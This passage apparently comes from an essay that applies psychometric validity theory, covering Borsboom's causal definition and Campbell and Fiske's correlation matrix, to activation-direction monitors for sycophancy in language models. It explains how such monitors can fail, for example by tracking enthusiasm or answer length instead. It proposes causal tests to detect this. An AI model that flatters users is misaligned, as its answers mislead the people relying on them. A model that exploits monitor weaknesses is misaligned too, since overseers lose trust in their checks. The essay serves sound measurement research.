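Some psychologists think that correlations are the wrong basis for validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Borsboom's 2003 dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives an example. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance, but someone who measures the loudness is not measuring the brightness.

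Borsboom applies the objection to Campbell and Fiske's method. A favourable matrix is helpful, but "no table of correlations, no matter how big" can replace an explanation of how the attribute produces the scores. The same is true of concept directions. If vectors derived from instructions and from stories both track enthusiasm instead of sycophancy, they will agree with each other as well as two true sycophancy vectors would. The matrix can reveal this mistake only if enthusiasm is one of its traits.

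Steering shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour, but a monitor is valid only if differences in the trait change the projection score. One of these causal relationships can hold without the other. For example, a speedometer measures a car's speed, but moving its needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. To test a monitor causally, a researcher could edit answers to make them more sycophantic while keeping their length and tone the same, then check whether the scores rise. This is easier with a language model than with people, because the researcher can rerun the model on any text and inspect the steps between the text and the score.

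The causal definition also doesn't cover how well a test measures an attribute, which developers need to know. Borsboom treats validity as all or nothing and leaves the quality of measurement to reliability and bias. The earlier score T + 0.6N would count as valid for sycophancy because sycophancy affects it, even though answer length affects it too. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep the causal definition but require the causal relationship to be strong enough. They also distinguish a procedure's potential for valid measurement from the validity of the particular scores it produces. By analogy, an extraction recipe could have this potential and still give a poor sycophancy vector in a particular model.

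Campbell and Fiske's method can assess how well a direction measures a trait, and it can rule out bad measures without a full causal explanation. If sycophancy strongly affects two projection scores, and the texts vary widely in sycophancy, the scores should correlate unless something else cancels the effect. When two reliable scores don't correlate on such texts, at least one is a poor measure of sycophancy. In the 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings and word-association tests correlated only weakly, which showed that they could not both be good measures, even without a theory of how either worked.
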